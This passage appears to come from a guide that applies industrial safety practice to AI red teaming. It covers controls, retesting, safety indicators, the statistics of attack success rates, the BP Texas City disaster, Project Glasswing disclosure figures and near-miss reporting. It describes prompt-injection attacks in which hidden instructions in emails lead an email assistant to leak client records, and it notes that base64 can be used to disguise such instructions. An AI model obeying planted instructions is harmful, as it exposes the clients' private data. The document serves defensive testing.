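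**Engineering controls.** The company could put a permission check between the model and the mail server. Ordinary code would block any message to an address outside an approved list, regardless of the model's output. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why the check has to be outside the model. They advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output and reveal any private information in that input. The check can still fail if the approved list includes the wrong person or a partner whose account a criminal has taken over.

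Microsoft used a similar approach for the video application with the outdated component. The developers updated the component, which fixed the known flaw, and moved it to an isolated environment where it couldn't reach the network. Isolation would limit the damage if someone found another flaw in it.

**Administrative controls.** The assistant could ask the employee to approve each message. This would help with similar names, because the employee knows which Alex should get the file. It would help less with hidden instructions, because someone who approves forty messages a day will probably stop reading them closely. The company should rate approval as an administrative control, because the software can force a person to click but the protection depends on what the person notices. This rating is debatable, since Liberati and colleagues classed software that made a pharmacist check each prescription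 as an engineering control, and an approval screen works the same way.

**Protective equipment.** The nearest equivalent is a warning that the assistant makes mistakes and that users should check the recipient. The comparison is loose because gloves protect the person who wears them, while the clients whose records leak will never see the warning.

### Where filters and safety training belong

AI developers rely heavily on two controls that don't fit neatly into any level of the hierarchy. A filter scans the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks dangerous. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or ignore instructions from strangers. A filter resembles a machine guard, and a retrained model resembles a safer substitute. Neither needs any effort from the user, which would put both near the top.

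However, these controls stop only some attacks, whereas a machine guard stops every hand. The assistant already has a filter on incoming mail, and 12 of 200 malicious emails still worked. Suppose a better filter cuts the success rate from 6% to 1% per attempt, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who sends 50 emails would then have about a 39% chance of at least one success, down from 95%. But an attacker who sends 300 would have a 95% chance.

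Bullwinkel and colleagues say that such techniques can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. They cite theoretical work showing that for any output a model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. In their view, the realistic goal is to make an attack not worth carrying out. Filters and training help with that, especially when an attacker has to pay for each attempt or risks getting caught.

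A company should therefore record training and filters as measures that lower the likelihood of harm, and use permissions to limit its severity. Permissions can't always do that. Microsoft's red team has tested how chatbots respond to people who express thoughts of self-harm, and in those conversations the chatbot's words can themselves cause harm. A permission check would help only if it kept the chatbot out of such conversations entirely, which could leave a distressed person without a useful answer. For hazards like this, training and filters may be most of what is available, so the company has to test them more often.

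### What should trigger a retest

A control that works today may not work after the next update. Factories deal with this through management of change, which requires them to review hazards again before a planned change takes effect. If a factory wants to run thicker steel through a press, someone first checks whether the sheets still fit under the guard.

The same rule works well for AI, provided the company decides in advance which changes count. The table gives a possible list for the email assistant.

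| Change | Why an earlier result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model may follow hidden instructions more readily or understand disguised ones | All saved attacks, then a new round by human testers |
| New system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The new wording may drop a rule that blocked an attack | All saved attacks, run automatically |
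| New tool or permission | The assistant can do new kinds of harm, and the tool may have flaws of its own | New threat model, manual attacks and an ordinary security test |
| New data source | Outsiders may have another place to hide instructions | Hidden instructions planted in that source |
| New user group | People may use other languages, make other mistakes or handle more sensitive material | Typical requests from those users, as well as attacks |
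| New or altered control | A fix may open another route or stop the assistant from doing its job | The original attack, variations on it and normal tasks |

A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to manipulate. Larger models can also read encodings such as base64 that smaller models can't, so attackers can use these encodings to disguise instructions.

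New tools have their own weaknesses. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI assistants to other systems. Fixes were available for five flaws that the firm had made public, but many that it had reported privately still had none in late November 2026. If the company connects its assistant to its calendar through such software, it should test the connection as well as the model.

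Sometimes an old result does carry over. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in four languages after running the final stage of training only in English, and the refusals held up surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that this may not apply to languages with less training data, and only a retest can show whether it does.

Some triggers for a retest come from outside the company. ISO 45001 also requires a response to new information about a hazard, so a newly published attack should prompt a retest even if the product hasn't changed. If the company rents its model from a supplier, its contract needs to require notice of updates. Otherwise, the model could change without the company knowing that a retest was due.

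### Break-fix rounds and regression tests

Each fix changes the system, so testing and repair have to alternate. In what Microsoft calls a break-fix cycle, its red team attacks the system, developers respond to what the team finds, and the team attacks again, until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this method on the Phi-3 models. Because a fix may create new risks, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together continuously, may make a system harder to attack than a single round of red teaming would.

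Between rounds, the company can reuse its old findings as regression tests. In software engineering, a regression is the return of a fault that had already been fixed. The red team saves the emails and attachments that fooled the assistant, and a program sends them to each new version before release. OpenAI's automated evaluations, which grew out of its human red teaming campaigns, serve much the same purpose.

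A retest with too few attempts can make an unfixed problem look fixed. Suppose the developers do nothing about the malicious emails, which succeed 6% of the time. A retest with 20 attempts would still show no successes 29% of the time, and the team would close the finding. With 200 attempts, that would almost never happen. But even a clean result in 200 attempts is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

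A larger problem is that the developers may have fixed only the example. If they train the model on the exact emails in the test set, or write a filter that looks for the same phrases, the assistant will pass the retest but fail when somebody rewords the instruction. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with public AI benchmarks. Optimizing for a fixed test can improve scores but worsen performance in real use, and the test may miss security flaws that appear only after release.

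In a useful retest, the team repeats the original attack, then tries versions with different wording, languages and file types. It hides some of these versions from the developers so that they can't tune the fix to them. A tester who knows how the fix works then tries to get around it, which is a much harder test, as later sections show. The team also gives the assistant ordinary work, because a filter that blocks every email would pass all the attack tests but be useless.

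Controls outside the model are easier to retest, which is another reason to start at the top of the hierarchy. A tester can check the permission list without having to fool the model, by sending the code a request for a forbidden address and seeing whether the code blocks it. The code should respond the same way every time, so a tester can learn more about it from a few hundred well-chosen requests than about a filter from thousands of prompts.

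### When discovery outruns repair

All of this takes time, and AI is making flaws much easier to find. The best public record of what happens after flaws are found comes from ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets outside organizations use its models to search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws in open-source software to its maintainers and tracks those reports in a public ledger.

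VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger as of November 2. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists the other entries: 4,866 more flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 193 it had not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

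That figure is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while only 217 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The choice of count also affects VulnCheck's comparison, in which Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in September, so the increase by Anthropic's measure was 208.

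The backlog grew by either count. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) quotes figures for May 22 of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By November, the share of flaws with a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Models find candidate flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic also sends some reports without this review, including to maintainers who ask for them, so the maintainers have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, assessed 34 such reports, according to Poireault. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity. Maintainers also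 can't rely on the model's ratings to decide what to read first. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

Duplicate reports add to the workload. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its total of reported flaws fell between October and November partly because many turned out to duplicate its other findings. An AI red team that sends developers forty prompts for one hazard would waste their time in the same way.

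Slowing down is also risky, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as the reason for cutting the usual wait from 90 days to 30 before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw, starting with reports made in January 2027. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Anthropic will still agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before it sends one project a large batch.

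An AI company has an advantage over Anthropic here, because it can order its own developers to make repairs. Companies in Project Glasswing that fix their own products appear to move faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reports, for example, that one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches. Careful checking also seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that verifies each flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

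If a red team confirms 30 findings a month and the product team can fix 10, the backlog will reach 240 in a year. The company could set a limit on open high-risk findings. Once the number of open findings reached that limit, the testers would stop looking for more and instead merge duplicates, retest fixes and help developers find controls that close several findings at once. For example, removing the assistant's ability to send would deal with all three findings in its row. The product manager could also use this as a temporary measure, switching off sending today and restoring it when the permission check has passed its tests.

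## Measuring safety before and after harm

Once the permission check passes its tests and the email assistant can send messages again, someone will ask whether the product is safer. Directors, insurers and customers ask factory managers the same question. Managers can answer with lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened, or with leading indicators, which measure preventive work or the state of the controls before harm happens. For about fifty years, most American companies have relied on one lagging indicator, the injury rate.

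### The injury rate and its statistics

The usual version is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). Under US rules, a work-related injury or illness is recordable if it makes someone lose consciousness, need treatment beyond first aid, miss work, or move to restricted duties or another job. The formula is:

TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A total recordable incident rate (TRIR) of 1.4 means 1.4 recordable incidents per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. Companies use the rate to choose contractors, compare sites and judge managers, and they often quote it to two decimal places.

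*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the rate is precise enough for these uses. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for each of three hypothetical companies. The interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well.

| Company | Incidents | Hours worked | TRIR | 95% interval |
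|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 35 to 1,126 |
| B | 7 | 980,000 | 1.4 | 0.69 to 2.95 |
| C | 24 | 6,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.54 to 1.19 |

Company A is new and had an accident in its first week or so, from which a customer can learn almost nothing. The difference between B and C could easily be luck, although a customer might well hire C because its rate is little more than half of B's. The two intervals overlap, and if B and C had the same underlying rate, B would still have seven or more of the 31 incidents about 13% of the time.

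Luck matters even more at a smaller company. A company with 100 workers and a true rate of 1 has a 37% chance of a year with no recordable incidents and a 26% chance of a year with two or more, even if its safety doesn't change. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 300 million worked hours, a year's work for 150,000 people, to report a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way.

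They also analyzed monthly records from ten construction companies. They describe changes in TRIR as 96% to 98% random because their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. Past rates predicted future rates reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. Trends in TRIR were also not associated with deaths, which is evidence against the old "accident pyramid", the idea that minor injuries and deaths occur in a fixed ratio and share the same causes.

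The 96% to 98% figure describes how poorly the models predicted injuries, so it doesn't mean that safety work has almost no effect on injuries. The finding about deaths is also less certain than it sounds, because deaths are so rare that a weak link would be hard to detect. But small counts vary by chance at any company, so a manager who gets a bonus because TRIR fell from 1.4 to 0.8 in a year may have been lucky.

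### What the injury rate missed at Texas City

In July 2004, managers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180.

According to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, the disaster happened as workers were restarting part of the refinery after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a tall stack that had no flare to burn it off. The liquid formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling pickup truck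 probably ignited. Those who died were contractors working in and around nearby office trailers.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, examined BP's five American refineries and distinguished between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and similar failures, which can cause fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect personal accidents, since a tower that nearly overflows adds no injuries to the count. The panel found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety.

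Other numbers at Texas City were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of incidents in which material escaped from pipes or vessels rose from 399 to 607 a year. In March 2004, a ruptured pipe caused a fire that did $30 million in damage. The stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and neither BP nor the previous owner had investigated them. BP therefore had a better indicator than the injury rate, but CSB notes that the company tracked the leaks without managing them.

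The refinery also tracked the share of its process safety repairs and other actions that it completed on time. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager in charge of process safety said it had fallen since the company dropped the measure from its bonus formula in 2003. The drop may not be a good argument for including safety indicators in bonuses, because CSB also found that staff often checked off safety requirements they hadn't met. Some of the actions counted in the earlier 95% may have been completed only on paper.

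The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published a standard for process safety indicators in 2010 in response to a CSB recommendation. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* explains that the standard has four tiers, which run from clearly defined consequences to earlier signs of trouble. The first two are suitable for nationwide public reporting, and the other two are for use inside each plant. According to a CSB evaluation, only the first two are standardized as rates, so companies can't readily compare their results on the others.

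A red team could repeat BP's mistake by combining mild and severe harms in one figure. Suppose it attacks the email assistant 1,000 times a month, 950 times to get a rude reply and 50 times to extract client records. At first, 95 of the rudeness attacks and 5 of the record attacks succeed. Developers then make the assistant more polite, and successful rudeness attacks fall to 19 while successful record attacks stay at 5. The overall attack success rate has dropped from 10% to 2.4%, but the assistant gives away client records as often as before. The company should report severe hazards separately.

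### The evidence for leading indicators

Companies can measure prevention directly, for instance by counting inspections, training sessions or overdue repairs. *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) looked for evidence that such measures are connected with fewer accidents. It found 48 studies published since 2010, most often from construction and energy companies.

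Of the 48 studies, 27 provided evidence that at least some leading indicators were associated with better safety outcomes. The effect was unclear in 20 and absent in one. These results are favorable, but the studies are weak. All of them were observational, so none can show that acting on an indicator prevented injuries. For example, a company that starts counting inspections may also be buying better machines, which could explain a drop in injuries. The reviewers rated 41 of the studies (85%) as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

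The details are less encouraging than the total. All 15 studies of a new guideline, tool or process linked it to better outcomes, but only three reported whether the link was statistically significant. Only two studies examined audits and inspections, which a company using ISO 45001 would do routinely, and one of them found no relationship. About half the studies tested several indicators together, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered. Successful programs may also be more likely to be published, and the reviewers could not obtain 50 of the 266 papers they wanted to read.

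Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that, for now, leading indicators may be most useful when an organization designs them for its own setting and uses them to check its most important controls. This suits a red team well, because it has no industry-wide figures to compare itself with and can test its controls far more often than a factory can.

### Counting controls on serious hazards

*Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes a way to measure safety controls in construction. An observer visits a crew at work and lists the hazards that could kill someone. The score is the percentage of those hazards that have an adequate control.

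The observer decides which hazards are serious by their physical energy. Earlier research found that contact with more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of a 110-pound load that has fallen ten feet, is most likely to cause a serious injury or death. Observers don't usually need to calculate the energy, because 13 icons, for hazards such as suspended loads and heavy vehicles near people on foot, cover about 85% of the high-energy hazards in the literature.

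A control counts as a "direct control" only if it passes three tests. It must target that particular hazard. When people install, check and use it properly, it must remove the energy or bring a worker's exposure below 1,500 joules. And it must still work if someone makes an honest mistake during the job. Training and warning signs fail the third test. The guard on the stamping press could pass all three, but an observer who finds it propped open has to count it as absent.

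In the worked example, a crew uses a crane to install a small structure over a pipe. The observer finds nine high-energy hazards. Five have direct controls, including the nearby power lines, which are switched off. The four without direct controls are the hanging load, its swing, a heavy machine moving among workers, and passing traffic. The crew's score is 5 out of 9, or 56%.

One visit is weak evidence of how good the crew is, since the 95% interval for 5 out of 9 runs from 27% to 81%. But observations accumulate much faster than injuries. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell estimate that a company making 100 safety observations a month could collect more than 1,000 hazard assessments a year. They acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether the score predicts injuries. They classify the score as neither leading nor lagging because they reserve "leading" for safety activities, but it is a leading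 indicator under the broader definition, which includes the state of controls.

An AI company could easily adapt the method. AI hazards have no common unit like the joule, but the company could count every hazard that its register rates 4 or 5 out of 5 for severity. The first two tests would stay much the same. The third would require the control to work even when an attacker has fooled the model. The email assistant's filter and an approval screen would both fail this test, but a permission check outside the model could pass, as could removing the assistant's ability to send email. Some hazards, such as a chatbot's replies to a person in crisis, may never have a direct control, but the score would at least show how many severe hazards depend on training and filters.

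### What an attack success rate can show

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. It resembles an injury rate, with attempts in place of hours worked, and both rates are unreliable when counts are small.

Suppose the company tightens the email assistant's filter twice and sends it 200 malicious emails before and after each change. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, the same kind Hallowell and colleagues used for injuries.

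| Test | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| After the first change | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| After the second change | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

The ends of a Wilson interval come from this formula, where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

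The second change seems to have cut the success rate by two-thirds, but the drop could be due to chance. Even if the change had done nothing, the eight successes in the last two tests would split at least as unevenly as 6 and 2 about 28% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 3% to 1%, the team would need about 770 attempts in each test.

The two changes together almost certainly helped, because a split as uneven as 12 and 2 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The intervals for those two tests still overlap slightly, which shows that overlap is only a rough guide, so the team should test the difference directly.

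Suppose a later version blocks all of 300 malicious emails. If the attack's true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate could therefore still be about 1%, and at that rate an attacker who sent a million emails would succeed about 10,000 times. The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the rate, after a test with no successful attacks, as 3 divided by the number of attempts. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit here, 1.3%.

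Kaur (2026) uses the same arithmetic in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to argue that safety tests are informative about common harms and nearly useless for very rare ones. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 1%, it would give no harmful answers to all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the rate is lower. If the true rate were 0.1%, a clean result would occur 59% of the time. To keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%.

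For even rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for bigger tests and look for other kinds of evidence. For example, a programmer can read the permission check's code and show that it blocks every address outside the approved list, which no number of test emails could establish.

### Independence and representative sampling

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Red teams often break this assumption by writing one attack and generating many variations on it. If the filter detects the first version, it will probably detect most of the rest.

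Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each family of similar attacks and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose the 200 emails consist of eight families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, so the emails provide about as much information as 59 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends calculating the interval with a model that allows for clustering.

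Published results often leave out the information needed to make such a correction. In its report on the model Claude 2, Anthropic wrote that 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. A reader therefore can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response. In nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm, and none that described how the attempts were related.

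A human tester who changes each attack in response to the last one has also made a single trial, even if it took a hundred messages. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which is the most serious problem with assuming independence. A later section discusses this problem.

The second assumption is that the test attacks are a representative sample of the attacks the product will face. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which attacks were sampled. If all 300 emails are in English and the attacker writes in Polish, a clean result puts no upper limit on the attacker's success rate.

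Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular set of harmful prompts with 9,089 requests from real chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' requests. They could still be good tests, since most users aren't attackers and a good attack might look nothing like ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The company with the email assistant could build a small one from the suspicious messages in its mail logs.

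A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety if the attack does little to distinguish a safe product from an unsafe one. Suppose a red team's campaign would break 90% of badly protected products and 10% of well-protected ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a well-protected product as against a badly protected one. But if it would break 85% of the well-protected products, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a well-protected product. Kaur therefore recommends trying the attack on a model known to have the weakness. For the email assistant, the team could run the campaign against a copy with its filter switched off. If the attacks fail there too, their failure against the real product is very weak evidence of safety.

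### When two success rates are comparable

Even large, well-sampled tests can mislead if they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, with examples from published work, that researchers often compare attack success rates that are not comparable.

The first problem is that an attack's measured success rate depends on the number of tries. One study reported that its new attack method succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an older one. But the new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and was counted as successful if any of them worked, while the older method had one try. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests 50 times each to a version of Meta's Llama 2, with no special attack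 method, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

Success rates also depend on which prompts are tested. Another study reported high success rates for ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and judged that complying with one would clearly break the rules. They considered seven borderline and two plainly allowed, so a model that answered those two hadn't failed a safety test.

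The third problem is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. If the judge recognizes a share T of the real successes and wrongly flags a share F of the failures, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = T × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers can break exactly half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of errors on each system. The measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%, so one system looks much safer than the other.

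Judge errors are especially troublesome when successes are rare. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. A true success rate of 1% would appear as 2.9%. If developers fixed the problem completely, the test would still show 2%, and they might spend weeks looking for a flaw that no longer existed. When successes are this rare, someone should check every flagged attempt by hand, along with a sample of the attempts the judge marked as failures.

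The company can compare the attack success rates for two versions of its assistant if it uses the same attacks, number of tries and settings for both, and checks that the judge is equally accurate on each. It should be much more cautious about comparing its rate with a competitor's.

### Indicators for a red team, and how to game them

No single number covers everything a red team needs to know. A company could start with the indicators below and add more only if someone will use them.

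| Indicator | How to calculate it | Type | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the attack routes in the register that the team has tested on the current version | Leading | Try each route once, or leave difficult routes out of the register |
| Time to first success | Median hours of skilled work before a tester's first successful attack | Leading | Hire inexperienced testers or withhold information from them |
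| Attack success rate | Successes divided by attempts, for each severe hazard | Leading | Add attacks that never work, or allow fewer tries |
| Time to repair | Median days from confirming a finding to passing a retest | Leading | Delay confirmation, or fix the easy findings and leave the rest open |
| Recurrence | Share of repaired findings that work again within six months | Leading if a tester finds them, lagging if they cause harm | Record a returning flaw as a new one, or don't retest |
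| Direct controls | Share of severe hazards with a control that works even when the model is fooled | Leading | Lower the severity score of an uncontrolled hazard |
| Confirmed incidents | Real leaks and other harms per million messages | Lagging | Define "incident" narrowly, or don't look |

The attack success rate is a leading indicator because the attacks it counts succeeded in a test, where no client lost any records. Only the last row, and recurrence in some cases, measures real harm. The company needs that row even though the counts will usually be too small to show a trend, because one real leak may reveal a route that the testers never considered. A count of zero is also less reassuring than it would be in a factory, where a worker with a crushed hand knows about it, because a company may not notice that its assistant has sent a file to a stranger.

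Coverage depends on the quality of the register. The email assistant has three known routes to a leak, so a team that tests all three has 100% coverage. If the company then connects the assistant to its calendar and nobody updates the register, coverage stays at 100% even though outsiders have a new place to hide instructions. Someone outside the product team should maintain the list of routes, and a route should count as tested only after a minimum number of attempts.

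Time to first success should account for testers who never succeed. Suppose five testers have 40 hours each. Three break the assistant after 3, 7 and 12 hours, and two give up. The median is 12 hours, since the two who gave up would have needed more than 40. If the team leaves them out, the average of the other three is about 7 hours, which makes the assistant look weaker than it is. When testers repeat a fixed attack, the measure adds no information beyond the success rate, because an attack that works 6% of the time will take about 17 attempts on average. It's more useful when people are inventing new attacks. As AI tools make testers faster, the company should also record the number of attempts and the cost, because a shorter time could reflect better tools instead of a weaker product.

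Time to repair can look good while the worst problems remain open. If developers fix ten minor findings in two days each and leave two severe ones open for 200 days, the median time for completed repairs is still two days. The company should also report the age of the oldest open severe finding. Recurrence is a useful check on hasty repairs, since a developer who blocks only the exact wording of an attack will have a short repair time but a high recurrence rate. But a team that retests more thoroughly will also find more recurrences, so a rise doesn't always mean that repairs have gotten worse.

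Kaur recommends that developers register in advance which harms they will test, how they will sample attacks, what rate they want to be able to detect, and what result would change their decision. This can prevent some gaming, because a team that dislikes its first result could otherwise keep testing until the figure improves, or drop the attacks that worked best. Kaur also suggests that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret.

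Rules help less when people's pay depends on the metric. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell warn that any safety metric can encourage underreporting and manipulation once a company attaches incentives to it, and they want companies to use their metrics for learning instead of comparison. Red teams need to be especially careful because they control how hard they search for failures. A team whose bonus depends on a low attack success rate can try less hard, while a team paid by the number of findings can submit many versions of the same one.

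Someone should still have to respond to the indicators even if they don't affect bonuses. At Texas City, the number of leaks rose for two years without triggering a decision. The company with the email assistant could set a level for each indicator at which a named person must act. For example, if any test attack got client records past the permission check, the product manager would have to switch off email sending that day.

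## Reporting near misses and learning from them

A company with one or two real leaks a year can't learn much from counting them. Safety managers have the same problem with deaths and serious injuries, so they also collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. If a worker at a stamping press pulls a hand back just in time, the factory can find out that the guard was open before anyone gets hurt.

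### The accident pyramid

The idea that small events warn of large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In the 1930s he estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without any injury. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a pyramid. In 1966 Frank Bird analyzed more than 1.7 million accident reports and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines for intensive care units, points out that people call Heinrich's ratio a "law" although it was only an estimate.

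Many companies concluded that reducing the events at the bottom of the pyramid would reduce deaths at the top in proportion. That would require shared causes and a stable ratio, but the ratio varies. British data from the mid-1990s showed 2,754 minor injuries for each death, while a study of confined spaces found 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. In American construction, the rate of nonfatal injuries fell steeply between 2010 and 2021 while the death rate leveled off, which fits the earlier finding that injury rates don't track deaths.

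Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on 27,446 American mines by checking whether lesser events at a mine in one year raised the odds of a death there the next year. Every kind of event did when analyzed separately. But bigger mines have more lesser events and more deaths, so they also ran a model that controlled for hours worked and the other kinds of event.

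| Event in the previous year | Odds of a death multiply by, taken alone | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Events without injuries predicted deaths when ordinary injuries didn't, probably because American mines have to report only certain kinds of injury-free events. These include roof falls, explosions, long-burning fires and failures of hoisting equipment, any of which could kill someone. The effect is too small for a manager to forecast deaths with, but it suggests that what could have happened in an event matters more than whether it caused a minor injury.

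*The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same*, a 2024 study of 38 construction incidents, supports the same conclusion. Safety experts who didn't know the outcomes looked for seven possible causes in each case. A direct control, which works even if a worker makes a mistake, was missing in all 13 serious or fatal cases but in only one of the 13 minor injuries. Crews lacked an adequate work plan or didn't follow the one they had in 92% of the serious cases and 23% of the minor ones. The other five possible causes didn't differ significantly.

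The study also included 12 incidents that could have caused a serious injury but didn't, and found no significant differences between these and the serious cases. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears. The researchers counted an incident as potentially serious only if a direct control was missing, so the two groups were bound to match on that factor. With so few cases, the study could also have missed moderate differences in other factors.

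Studying minor accidents can still help us understand deaths from the same hazard. Bellamy's research on Dutch accidents, cited in the construction study, found that fatal and nonfatal accidents of the same type had the same causes, though in different proportions. Unlike a paper cut in the office, a pinched finger at the press may be a sign that someone could crush a hand there.

A company can therefore drop the fixed ratios and still investigate events that could have been severe. It should rate each report by the worst outcome that was realistic at the time. If the email assistant almost sends a client's file to a stranger, the company should find out why, even if it also has a hundred complaints about rude replies.

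### How NASA handles a pilot's report

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

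The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, paid for a reporting system and asked NASA to run it because NASA doesn't investigate or punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and has since received more than 2.3 million reports.

Suppose a pilot misreads a painted marking at night and taxis onto closed pavement, but no harm results. The pilot can describe the mistake on an online form, as can controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and anyone else involved. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They combine it with any other reports of the same event, and one of them may phone the pilot with questions. After the analysis, NASA returns the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, removes all other identifying details and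 destroys the original.

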